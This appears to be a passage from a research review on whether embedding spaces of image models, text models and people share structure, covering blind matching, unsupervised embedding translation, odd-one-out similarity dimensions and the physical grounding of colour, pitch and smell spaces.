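where d_X and d_Y are the distances in the two spaces. Suppose an image model gives the distances cat–dog 1.0, cat–car 2.0 and dog–car 2.4. A text model has three unlabelled vectors with the distances PR 1.1, PQ 2.1 and QR 2.5. The pairing cat = P, dog = R, car = Q has a cost of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.03, counting each pair once. Swapping the cat and the dog raises the cost to 0.35, and the other four pairings cost more still.

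Two sets of three items can be matched one-to-one in six ways, two sets of ten in 3.6 million ways, and two sets of forty in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. No known method solves every large case efficiently. The general form of the objective allows partial matches between one item and several others, which makes approximate solutions easier to compute.

### Blind matching of images and text

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested whether image and text embeddings can be matched without parallel data. For each category, they computed one average vector from its images and another from several phrases naming it. They then searched for the pairing of image and text averages with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost.

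With ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries, most combinations of models beat the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, did best, reaching 80% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 collection with one language model and 100% on a similar collection, CINIC-10, with another. In one comparison on ten categories, the pairing at the true minimum was always right, while two standard solvers that only approximate the minimum averaged 34% and 38% accuracy.

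Schnaus and colleagues accurately matched some larger sets, of up to about 40 categories, but they had used the correct pairs to choose categories that both models arranged alike. Their result therefore doesn't show that someone without the correct pairs could match an arbitrary list of 40 categories. Their solver also becomes impractical near 100 categories.

Even the small tests relied on labels to decide which images to average together. When the researchers instead let an algorithm group the images and then matched the groups to category names, their best combination classified 51% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is well above chance but far below ordinary classifiers.

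A control experiment in the same paper gives another reason for caution, because it shows that some of the structure images share with text is already in the pixels. Image-text agreement fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of the correct pairs, and the same happened with untrained image networks and raw pixels, although their agreement was lower overall. For example, photos of animals often have similar green backgrounds, which alone makes their vectors resemble each other.

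The same technique can compare models with people, for instance on colours or objects. In *Investigating fine- and coarse-grained structural correspondences between deep neural networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) matched models to human similarity judgements of 1,854 objects. Models trained like CLIP matched people well, both object by object and by broad category. Models trained on images alone matched people only to a limited degree, although they still clustered objects in ways that reflected people's broad categories. This is compatible with DINOv2's success with ten very different categories, because such categories require little fine detail.

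### Translating text models without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between text models from two unrelated piles of vectors. They encoded a million passages with one model and a million different passages with the other, all from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. Small networks convert each model's vectors to a shared space and back out again. Training pushes the translation to meet several conditions:

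- A separate network can't distinguish the translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector to the other space and back returns the original.
- The dot products between texts stay the same after translation.
- Moving a vector into the shared space and back to its own space also returns the original.

If both models placed their texts at the corners of a square, a translation that rotated the square by 90 degrees, and reversed the rotation when translating back, would satisfy all these conditions but match every text to the wrong vector. The method can succeed only because real collections of text vectors are irregular enough to rule out such solutions.

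Three of the models in the main tests, GTE, E5 and Stella, were built on the same earlier network, BERT. Their vectors usually found the right match with no translation at all, probably because the models inherited their axes from BERT. Pairs with different starting networks are the real test:

| Test | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the same collection | 8,192 | 82–100% |
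| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP's text encoder, same collection | 8,192 | 0–72% |

On medical records, top-1 accuracy for translations from the Granite model to GTE dropped from 95% to 8%, but the average cosine between a translation and its target only dropped from 0.87 to 0.85. Medical records probably lie close together in these spaces, so a translation can land near the right region and still be closer to thousands of wrong records than to the right one.

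Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for a pair of unrelated models, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. The researchers reported the best of several runs, but a user without known pairs of matching embeddings would need another way to identify a good run.

Almost all of these results link one text model to another, including those with CLIP, which used its text encoder. In the one experiment that involved images, Jha and colleagues translated Granite's embeddings of captions into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 photos. The correct photo was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% using CLIP's own embeddings and 0.3% by chance. But CLIP's training had already aligned text with images, so vec2vec only had to connect two text encoders.

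A much simpler method can do the same job for text. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, combines blind matching, anchors and a rotation:

1. Group the vectors in each space into 20 clusters.
2. Match the two sets of cluster centres by comparing the cosines within each set.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors, and describe every vector by its cosines to them. Repeat the first three steps 30 times and join the descriptions, so that one bad match does little harm.
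4. Pair each vector in the first space with the average of the 50 vectors in the second whose descriptions are most similar.
5. Fit a rotation to these approximate pairs.
6. Translate the vectors, find their new nearest neighbours, refit the rotation, and repeat.

The averaging in step 4 is necessary because the two collections contain different sentences, so no vector has an exact partner. With about 26,000 sentences per model, top-1 accuracy was 96–100% for every pair of the five text models. A run took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

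For one pair of models, GTR and GTE, the method often settled on a worse solution until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. He could see this because he had the correct pairs to check against. Both halves of his data came from the same collection of questions and answers, so the high scores aren't evidence that the method would handle medical records better than vec2vec does.

### What a successful translation shows

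A linear map that closely fits its training items can still be weak evidence that one space can be translated into the other. When the embeddings have more coordinates than there are items, a linear map can usually send the items exactly to any targets, even randomly chosen captions, just as a probe can fit coin-flip labels.

Rotations are less flexible, but they can also fit wrong pairs. A rotation can map ten vectors at right angles to each other onto any other ten such vectors, in any order. Random vectors in a space with hundreds of coordinates are nearly at right angles, so a rotation fitted to a few wrong pairs can look almost as good as one fitted to the right ones. Testing the rotation on items left out of the fitting reveals the mistake, because a rotation fitted to wrong pairs would send new items to the right place only by chance.

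If a map between two embedding spaces works on new items, that is evidence that the models share structure, at least for items of that kind. A linear map can work even if one model stretches some directions far more than the other. The two spaces then contain the same information but have different distances and neighbours. If a rotation maps one space accurately onto the other, the distances match too.

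Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and modality, so their success with text models doesn't settle whether image and text models are converging. The small blind tests on images and text show that both kinds of model arrange some broad categories similarly, which both sides of that dispute accept.

### Recovering content from leaked embeddings

Many companies store text embeddings in databases. If the embeddings are stolen, translation makes it easier to recover the text without knowing which model produced them. An attacker can convert the vectors to the space of a familiar model and then apply existing tools that reconstruct text from embeddings.

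Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from Enron, the defunct energy company. For the best pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed some information, including names, dates and financial details, about as many as 80% of the emails, according to an automatic judge. This figure includes any leaked information, however vague. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval produced a garbled sentence about an upcoming expense statement.

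They also tried to identify diseases from translated embeddings of medical records by ranking 2,673 descriptions. For models with different starting networks, at least one of the top ten descriptions was correct for 9–36% of records, compared with 3–20% without translation and 76–100% for someone with the original encoder. The attack is much weaker on specialised text, but even inaccurate translation can reveal private information.

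The attacker needs many stolen vectors and a rough idea of what kind of text they represent. With 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, vec2vec reached 81% top-1 accuracy for one pair of models, but with 10,000 it reached only 1%. Dar's method reduces the computation enough to run on a laptop. Keeping the encoder secret therefore does little to protect a large database of ordinary text.

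## Do people and models sort objects by the same dimensions?

People and models group everyday objects by some of the same broad properties, such as being food or an animal, but only some of the dimensions behind their choices match closely. In one study, an image classifier relied more on appearance than people did, and in another study, two chat models relied on it less than people did. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one task, in which a person or a model picks the odd one out of three objects. The method that turns these choices into dimensions also restricts the form those dimensions can take.

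### The odd-one-out task

Most people would struggle to list the properties that make two objects seem alike, so researchers infer those properties from people's choices. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at photos of three objects and chose the one least similar to the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk might go together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine.

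The photos show 1,854 objects from THINGS, a database of everyday objects. These objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers can only sample them. In 2023, Hebart and colleagues released 4.7 million human judgements, which cover less than half a percent of the triplets.

To get dimensions from the choices, researchers give each object i a vector xᵢ of weights, none of them negative. The probability that objects i and j go together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

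p(i, j) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Training adjusts the weights to minimise −log p for the pairs people put together, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the weights. The penalty makes the vectors sparse, with most of an object's weights at or near zero.

Suppose there are only two dimensions:

| Object | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
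| Milk | 1 | 2 |
| Wine | 0 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

For tomato, milk and table, the dot products are 2 for tomato and milk and 0 for the other two pairs. Tomato and milk therefore go together with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1 + 1), or about 0.79. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a dot product of 4 and go together with probability of about 0.87. The probability for tomato and milk falls to 0.12, although neither object's weights have changed.

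Rotating all the vectors would leave every dot product the same, but the weights can't be negative, which rules out most rotations. Here, any small rotation would give either the tomato or the wine a negative weight. If some objects score only on food and others only on drink, the only allowed change is to swap the two axes.

If every object has a positive weight on both dimensions, the dimensions can still be rotated somewhat, but the sparsity penalty rules out most of these rotations. For example, two objects at (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be rotated by up to about 27 degrees either way before a weight becomes negative. Their weights initially add up to 6. Rotating them as far as possible one way moves them to (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34), which lowers the sum to 5.37. The penalty therefore favours axes that pass through objects. Rotating as far as possible the other way gives the same sum, so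 two equally good solutions remain in this example.

This method gives 66 dimensions when fitted to the 4.7 million human judgements. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists names for them, including "food-related", "animal-related", "metallic or artificial", "red" and "long or thin". Others are less tidy, such as "coarse pattern or many things". People chose the names after the fitting by looking at the objects with the highest weights on each dimension.

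### People and an image classifier

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to people and to VGG-16, an older network that sorts photos into 1,000 categories. For people, they used the 4.7 million judgements. For VGG-16, they took 13 photos of each object, 24,102 in all, and recorded the 4,096 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer for each photo. For each of 20 million triplets of photos, they calculated the dot product of every pair, took the pair with the highest as the most similar, and counted the remaining photo as the odd one out.

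They then fitted sparse, non-negative weights to both sets of choices, using a Bayesian version of the method that starts with 150 dimensions and drops those that matter for too few objects. This left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network, which still captured 83% of the variance in similarity between images for people and 84% for the network.

Two raters from the laboratory, who did not know which dimensions came from people, labelled each one as visual (how an object looks), semantic (what people know about it), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated for people, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed ones. Mahner and colleagues also identified which dimension mattered most for each choice in a sample of 10 million triplets, and by this measure semantic dimensions were even more dominant for people.

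Four other networks showed the same bias towards appearance, though it was smaller in one of them, CLIP, which had learned from captions. Within VGG-16, the bias was stronger in earlier layers.

Mahner and colleagues also checked whether the network's dimensions really tracked the properties in their names. They first fitted a linear readout that predicts each dimension from the network's activations, so that they could score new images. It explained more than 75% of the variance in every dimension. They used it in three tests:

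- Heat maps showed which parts of a photo raised a dimension's score. These were generally the parts that the dimension's name would suggest.
- An image generator produced pictures that scored as high as possible on one dimension. The pictures tended to match the dimension's name.
- The researchers changed the colour, shape or background in a photo and measured the effect on the scores. The relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected.

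These dimensions met the usual standards of interpretability research. But the tests involved only the network, and the results looked different when the researchers compared its dimensions with people's.

### When the top images match but the dimensions don't

The human and network spaces were moderately similar overall, with an RSA of 0.55. Mahner and colleagues then paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. A few pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the rest. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, so the overall similarity didn't come from those few pairs alone.

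One of the better matches between a human dimension and a network dimension was for animals. The images with the highest scores on both were animals, so the two dimensions would have been given the same name based on those images alone. But the human dimension also included animals that scored very low on the network's dimension, which in turn included natural objects, cages and mesh. Similarly, in a pair of dimensions for string, the network's dimension also included objects that weren't string-like, possibly because they were thin and curvy.

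These invented scores show how this can happen:

| Object | People's dimension | Network's dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 3 | 3 |
| Horse | 3 | 3 |
| Owl | 3 | 3 |
| Jellyfish | 2 | 0 |
| Birdcage | 0 | 2 |
| Wire mesh | 0 | 2 |
| Spoon | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0 |

The three highest-scoring objects are the same animals in both columns, and the correlation is 0.61, but the network's dimension misses one of the four animals and includes two objects that aren't animals. A generator that maximized the score would probably still produce a tiger or a horse, so it wouldn't reveal that the dimension also includes the cage. This mistake resembles that of a "dog" probe that detects grass, and it can be caught in a similar way, by examining the objects on which the two descriptions differ.

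Mahner and colleagues found that people and the network often picked the same odd one out based on different dimensions. Agreement on choices is therefore weaker evidence of shared dimensions than it might seem.

### Asking chat models

A chat model can do the task by answering a question, so researchers don't need access to its vectors. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices from each of two models, now several generations old. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received three photos for each choice. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it received each object's name and a dictionary-style description.

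The paper reports 66 dimensions for both models, the same number as for people, but only because the researchers kept the top 66 to match the human set. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both models and for people, which is somewhat better evidence that the three sets of choices are similarly complex.

| | Accuracy on new choices | Highest accuracy possible | Dimensions that match a human one |
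|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 31 of 66 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 42 of 66 |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | – |

The first column shows how well each set of dimensions predicts choices from the same source, where chance is 33.3%. The second estimates the best possible score, which is below 100% because neither people nor models always give the same answer to the same triplet. The dimensions come closest to that score when predicting people's choices.

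Du and colleagues counted two dimensions as a match if their correlation was above 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other, so the figures in the last column are generous. They also report that people and both models share 38 of the 66 dimensions, but with a threshold of 0.2, or 4% of the variance. Given what Mahner and colleagues found in pairs with much higher correlations, I would treat these as counts of related dimensions, not identical ones.

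People had dimensions for tubular shapes and for the colours white, red and black, which the models lacked. The models had narrower categories, such as livestock, headwear and vegetables, where people had broader ones. In one triplet, people chose based on the colour red, while ChatGPT-3.5 chose based on whether the objects were protective. Gemini had some dimensions for shape and for crowded or stacked objects, but none for particular colours, even though it received photos. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that representations from language models predicted human choices less accurately than the consistency of people's choices would allow, and that they diverged from people on visual dimensions.

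Du and colleagues found that people relied more on appearance than the models did, while Mahner and colleagues found that people relied on it less. The results are compatible if people rely on appearance less than an image classifier, which learns only from pixels and 1,000 category labels, but more than a chat model such as ChatGPT-3.5, which learned only from words. But different raters sorted the dimensions in the two studies, so the shares of visual dimensions aren't directly comparable.

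The studies also measured different things, because VGG-16's choices were computed from its vectors, while the chat models' choices came from their answers. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, using 48 objects. Similarities based on its answers correlated at only 0.38 with those based on its image vectors. Its answers were also much closer to people's judgements (0.70) than its vectors were (0.42). A chat model can therefore give human-like answers even if its image encoder doesn't arrange objects in a human-like way, and the results for ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini describe their answers more than their embedding spaces.

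Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photos of scenes. In one analysis, the Gemini dimensions matched brain activity about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and the ChatGPT-3.5 dimensions about 60% as well. The researchers used CLIP's features to predict where each scene would fall on each dimension, instead of having the models rate the scenes, so some of the match may come from CLIP. Probably not all of it does, because CLIP on its own matched brain activity less well than the human and Gemini dimensions did.

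### Training human similarity into vision models

Networks may contain much of the information behind human judgements but weight it differently than people do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a linear transformation fitted to the THINGS choices substantially improved agreement with people on images left out of the fitting. Concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the networks, but agreement was weak on sports-related and royal objects, especially for models trained on ImageNet.

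AligNet extends this idea to large vision models. The method, from *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It has three steps:

1. Train a "teacher" model to imitate human similarity judgements.
2. Use the teacher to generate similarity judgements for a large set of images.
3. Fine-tune existing vision models, the "students", on those judgements.

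The teacher is useful because people could never judge enough images to retrain a large model directly. To test the students, the researchers asked about 500 people to judge triplets at three levels: broad distinctions, fine distinctions within a category, and boundaries between categories. MPI CBS's *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a statement from one of the research institutes involved, reports a relative improvement of up to 93.5% on broad distinctions. A rise from 40% to 77.4%, for example, would be an improvement of that size. The statement also reports relative gains of 25–150% on other machine-learning tasks.

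The students also improved on fine distinctions, though by less. This surprised the researchers, because the teacher had been trained on THINGS judgements, which mostly concern broad differences and gave it no direct information about fine ones. At one of the three levels, the students' accuracy was higher than the human reliability score of 89.21%. This doesn't mean they judge better than people, because the correct answer was whatever most participants chose, and a model that always matches the majority will agree with it more often than individuals agree with one another.

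These gains show that training can move a model's similarity judgements towards people's, but not that the students use the same dimensions as people. Mahner and colleagues found that the same choices can come from different dimensions. A direct test would be to fit dimensions to a student's choices before and after AligNet and compare both sets with people's.

### Does the method create the dimensions?

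A sceptic could argue that people and models have similar dimensions because researchers force both sets of choices into the same form. The method always describes an object as a sum of a few properties, each present to some degree, and would do so even if people's sense of similarity had a different structure.

The form does rule out some natural dimensions. Suppose one dimension measures size, with a weight of 2 for large objects and 0 for small ones. Two large objects have a dot product of 4. Two small objects have a dot product of 0, the same as a large one and a small one, so this dimension can't explain why someone would group two small objects together. The method would need another dimension for smallness, so a scale with two ends tends to become two dimensions. Similarly, the separate entries for red, orange, white and black in the human list don't show that people represent colours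 as unrelated properties.

The choice of triplets also matters. If the objects fell into 20 equal categories, three random objects would all come from different categories about 86% of the time, and all from the same category once in 400 triplets. Broad categories would then explain most choices by almost any person or model that recognised the objects. It is therefore less surprising than it first appears that people and models share dimensions for food and animals.

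The number of dimensions also depends on the method and the data. The same human judgements gave 66 dimensions with one version of the method and 68 with another, and an earlier set of 1.46 million judgements gave 49. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* used a different method, Soft Ordinal Embedding, to analyse choices among 32 materials. Six dimensions were enough to account for GPT-4o's choices. GPT-4o and people agreed on 47% of the triplets, compared with 33% by chance.

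However, the constraints don't guarantee readable dimensions. When Du and colleagues applied the method to random representations, people couldn't interpret the results. SimCLR, a network trained only on images, had very few semantic dimensions. So the content of the dimensions comes from the choices, even if the method determines their form. Some evidence of shared dimensions also comes from outside the task. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with different designs and training goals, and found that some, including semantic ones, recurred across networks.

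The objection is much weaker against the differences between people and VGG-16, because Mahner and colleagues put both sets of choices through the same fitting procedure. The procedure alone therefore can't explain why people's dimensions were more semantic, but how the researchers obtained the choices might. People judged one photo of each object and could decide which properties mattered in each triplet, whereas the network's choices were computed from 13 photos per object using a fixed dot product. People asked to match objects by appearance would presumably rely on more visual dimensions. Mahner and colleagues call for more work on how instructions affect the comparison, and they leave open whether people rely mainly on visual features when they first recognise an object.

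## What ties the dimensions of human perceptual spaces to the physical world?

Controlled stimuli and discrimination thresholds tie people's perceptual spaces to the physical world. Researchers can produce light with a known spectrum or a tone with a known frequency, then measure how much it must change before people notice. This gives distances in the space a physical meaning, but it doesn't always determine the axes, and it works much less well for smell than for colour or pitch.

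### Building a map from judgements

A perceptual space is a map of how similar stimuli seem to people. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "qualia structure" for relations between experiences, such as red being closer to pink than to blue. To build the map, researchers give people pairs of stimuli and ask how different the two seem. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then places each stimulus at a point so that the distances between points match the answers.

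Someone who rates one difference 8 and another 4 may not mean that the first is exactly twice as large. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, therefore assumed only that larger dissimilarities should correspond to larger distances. His method works as follows:

1. Place the stimuli on a trial map.
2. List the map distances d in order of judged dissimilarity, starting with the most similar pair.
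3. Find the fitted distances d̂ that are as close as possible to d but never decrease along the list.
4. Calculate the stress, which measures the mismatch over all pairs:

stress = √[sum of (d − d̂)² / sum of d²]

5. Move the points to reduce the stress, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose a trial map places four colours on a line, with red at 0, orange at 2, yellow at 3 and green at 6:

| Pair, most similar first | Map distance d | Fitted distance d̂ |
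|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 2 | 1.5 |
| Orange–yellow | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red–yellow | 3 | 3 |
| Yellow–green | 3 | 3 |
| Orange–green | 4 | 4 |
| Red–green | 6 | 6 |

The top two distances are in the wrong order, so step 3 replaces both with their average. The stress is √(0.5/75), or about 0.08. Moving orange to either 1 or 1.5 lowers the stress to 0, so the order of the six distances doesn't determine a unique map.

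Adding stimuli leaves less freedom in where each one can be placed on a map, because the number of pairwise distances grows faster than the number of coordinates. Fourteen colours have 91 pairwise distances but only 28 coordinates on a flat map. Meulman writes in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling* that the main achievement of Kruskal and his colleague Roger Shepard was to recover distances from rank orders alone.

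Gösta Ekman's 1954 data set of colour similarities is a standard test for MDS. Two dimensions fit it very well, and in *Majorizing Stress Formula Two*, de Leeuw (2024) got almost identical maps from two versions of stress. He also mapped nine Dutch political parties from 1966. The fit was worse, and the position of one new party, D66, depended heavily on which version of stress he used. MDS can therefore produce a map even when the items have no physical scale.

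The map also has no unit. *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (2024) explains that doubling every distance in the map doubles the fitted distances too, so the factors cancel. A popular alternative, normalized stress, does depend on the map's size. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) points out that it equals 1 if the map shrinks to a point and has no upper limit if the map expands. But choosing a size that minimises such a score only matches the map to the rating scale, not to anything physical. Rotating the map doesn't change its distances, so a map made only from similarity judgements can be rotated as freely as CLIP's space.

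### From light to colour coordinates

Researchers can tie colour to the physical world because they know how light affects the eye. The retina has three types of cone cell, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. Researchers can predict a cone's response by multiplying the light's power at each wavelength by the cone's sensitivity there and adding up the products. Two lights that produce the same three responses look the same under the same viewing conditions.

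Color-matching experiments provide coordinates for lights. An observer adjusts the amounts of three fixed lights in a mixture until it looks identical to a test light beside it. For some test lights, the observer has to add one of the fixed lights to the test side, which counts as a negative amount. In 1931, the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) used averaged results from such experiments to define a standard observer, which converts any spectrum to three numbers, X, Y and Z.

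Equal distances in X, Y and Z don't look equally large, so in 1976 the CIE introduced CIELAB. It divides X, Y and Z by their values for a reference white and takes cube roots, with an adjustment for very dark colours:

L* = 116(Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16

a* = 500[(X/Xₙ)^(1/3) − (Y/Yₙ)^(1/3)]

b* = 200[(Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − (Z/Zₙ)^(1/3)]

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* axis runs from green to red, and the b* axis from blue to yellow. The difference between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance:

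ΔE = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²]

### A threshold as the unit

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that people detect reliably, for instance on 75% of trials where guessing would give 50%. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives a value for color of about 2.3 ΔE under controlled conditions.

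For example, a neutral grey surface that reflects 20% of the light has an L* of 51.8, about halfway between black and white. To raise L* by 2.3, the reflectance must increase to 22.1%. For a surface that reflects 80%, the same step requires an increase to 85.2%. CIELAB therefore links one perceptual unit to a physical change that a light meter can measure, although the size of that change depends on the starting reflectance.

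The threshold depends on the observer and the criterion. SPIE's *Colorimetry*, an excerpt from an optics handbook, gives a just-noticeable difference of ΔE = 1 instead of 2.3. The documentation of Colour, a software library, gives 2.3 but also lists ranges. In that list, only experienced observers notice a ΔE of 1 to 2, inexperienced observers notice 2 to 3.5, and people see two different colours above 5.

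CIELAB is also uneven, especially for blues, and later formulas such as CIEDE2000 correct some of this. A harder problem is that ΔE is less reliable for large differences. Bujack and colleagues (2022), in *The Non-Riemannian Nature of Perceptual Color Space*, found that a large colour difference looks smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up. A ΔE of 46 is 20 thresholds, but people won't necessarily see it as 20 times as large as one.

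### What physics leaves open in colour

Different spectra can look identical. Suppose light has only four wavelength bands. The short-wavelength cone responds to band 1, the medium cone adds up bands 2 and 3, and the long cone adds up bands 3 and 4:

| | Power in bands 1–4 | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light A | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Light B | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Nobody with these cones could tell the lights apart, and colour scientists call such pairs metamers. Each spectrum has a single point in colour space, which it can share with other spectra. If A and B are the light reflected from two fabrics, doubling the lamp's power in band 4 raises the long cone's response to 4 for A and 5 for B, so the fabrics no longer match.

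Context changes perceived colour too. A grey square looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, although the light from the square is the same. CIELAB adjusts for the reference white but not for what surrounds each patch.

Language may also affect perception. Taniguchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, were faster than English speakers at telling such shades apart. This difference in speed doesn't show that the two groups' discrimination thresholds differ.

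Hues form a loop, even though wavelengths form a line from violet to red. Purples, which have no single wavelength, fill the gap between the two ends and come from mixing light from both. The loop comes from how the visual system combines the cones' responses, not from the order of wavelengths.

The axes of CIELAB are partly a convention. Rotating a* and b* around the neutral point leaves every ΔE unchanged. The position of a colour at a* = 3 and b* = 4 can also be described by its distance from grey (5) and its hue angle (about 53 degrees). People more often talk about hue and vividness than about amounts of redness and yellowness. Thresholds can fix the distances between colours without determining which of these descriptions to use.

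### Pitch as a line and a helix

Pitch has a simpler physical scale. For pure tones in the range used in music, equal steps in pitch correspond roughly to equal ratios of frequency. Going from 220 to 440 hertz (Hz) sounds like the same step as going from 440 to 880 Hz, and each step is one octave. A tone's position on this line is

p = log₂(f/440)

where f is its frequency in hertz. Near 1,000 Hz, trained listeners can detect a change of a few hertz, which gives this space a threshold as well.

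Many listeners hear notes an octave apart as similar, and musicians give them the same letter. A straight line can't represent this, because it places an octave further apart than any smaller step. Shepard used a helix instead, with each turn covering one octave:

position = (cos 2πp, sin 2πp, hp)

The angle gives the note's place within the octave, and h sets how far the helix rises per turn. With h = 1, the distances are:

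| Step | On the line | Through the helix |
|---|---|---|
| One semitone | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Six semitones | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| One octave | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the helix, notes an octave apart are closer than notes six semitones apart.

The helix may depend more on experience than the line does. In *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing*, Jacoby and colleagues (2019) asked people in the United States and the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon to sing back short sequences of tones. Both groups roughly preserved the frequency ratios between the tones. When the tones were outside their singing range, Americans tended to shift them by whole octaves, but the Tsimane' did not.

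Pitch has its own version of metamers. Tones of 400, 600 and 800 Hz played together usually have the same pitch as a single 200 Hz tone, although the mixture contains no sound at 200 Hz.

### Separable and integral dimensions

People can attend to some dimensions separately but not others. The psychologist Wendell Garner tested this by timing people as they sorted stimuli by one property while another varied. The two properties are called integral if the irrelevant one slows people down, and separable if it doesn't. For example, the lightness and vividness of a single colour chip are integral, while size and brightness are usually separable.

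The two kinds of dimension also tend to combine differently in similarity judgements. If two stimuli differ by Δ₁ on one dimension and Δ₂ on the other, then

distance = (|Δ₁|ʳ + |Δ₂|ʳ)^(1/r)

For integral dimensions, r is close to 2, which gives the ordinary straight-line distance. For separable dimensions, r is closer to 1, so the differences add up. Differences of 3 and 4 give a distance of 5 when r is 2 and 7 when r is 1.

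This affects whether the judgements can determine the axes. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are 1.41 apart in a straight line, and rotating them doesn't change that distance. When r = 1, they are 2 apart, but rotating them by 45 degrees puts the second point at (1.41, 0) and reduces the distance to 1.41. Similarity judgements can therefore determine the axes of separable dimensions but not of integral ones. Size and brightness are separable, so people's judgements could determine the axes in the earlier example, which the data alone left open.

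Separable dimensions need not be statistically independent. People can attend to size and ignore brightness even if all the large objects in a room happen to be bright.

### Conceptual spaces

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors used this distinction in a theory of concepts. A domain, such as colour, is a set of integral dimensions that people can separate from all other dimensions. A natural property is a convex region of a domain, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste.

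Categories form convex regions if each has a typical example, or prototype, and every item belongs to the category with the nearest prototype. With prototypes at 0 and 10 on a line, the boundary is at 5. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, this rule always produces convex regions, in any number of dimensions.

A weakness of the theory is that stretching and bending a space can make an irregular region convex. The claim that categories are convex is therefore testable only if the distances are measured independently of the categories, for example from thresholds or similarity judgements.

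Colour categories also lack sharp boundaries. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) models them with 86 overlapping categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. A colour's degree of membership in a category is the product of its degrees of membership in the category's hue, saturation level and intensity level, so a colour that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 1 on these belongs to the category to degree 0.4. CIELAB distance doesn't capture category membership, since two colours a given distance apart may share a category in one part of the space and belong to different categories in another.

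### Smell

There is no agreed physical scale for ordering smells. Molecules differ in size, shape and chemical groups, and people have about 400 types of smell receptor, compared with three types of cone cell in the eye. Small chemical changes can also greatly alter how a molecule smells. The two forms of carvone are mirror images, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway.

Researchers can still build maps from similarity judgements of smells and look for a chemical formula that predicts the distances. Ravia and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Measure of Smell Enables the Creation of Olfactory Metamers*, using nearly 50,000 similarity ratings from 199 people. Their formula uses the chemical properties of two mixtures to calculate an angle between them. People found it very hard to distinguish mixtures less than 0.05 radians apart, and the researchers used this cutoff to design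 mixtures that smelled the same but shared no ingredients. Smell may therefore have a usable unit and threshold even without named axes.

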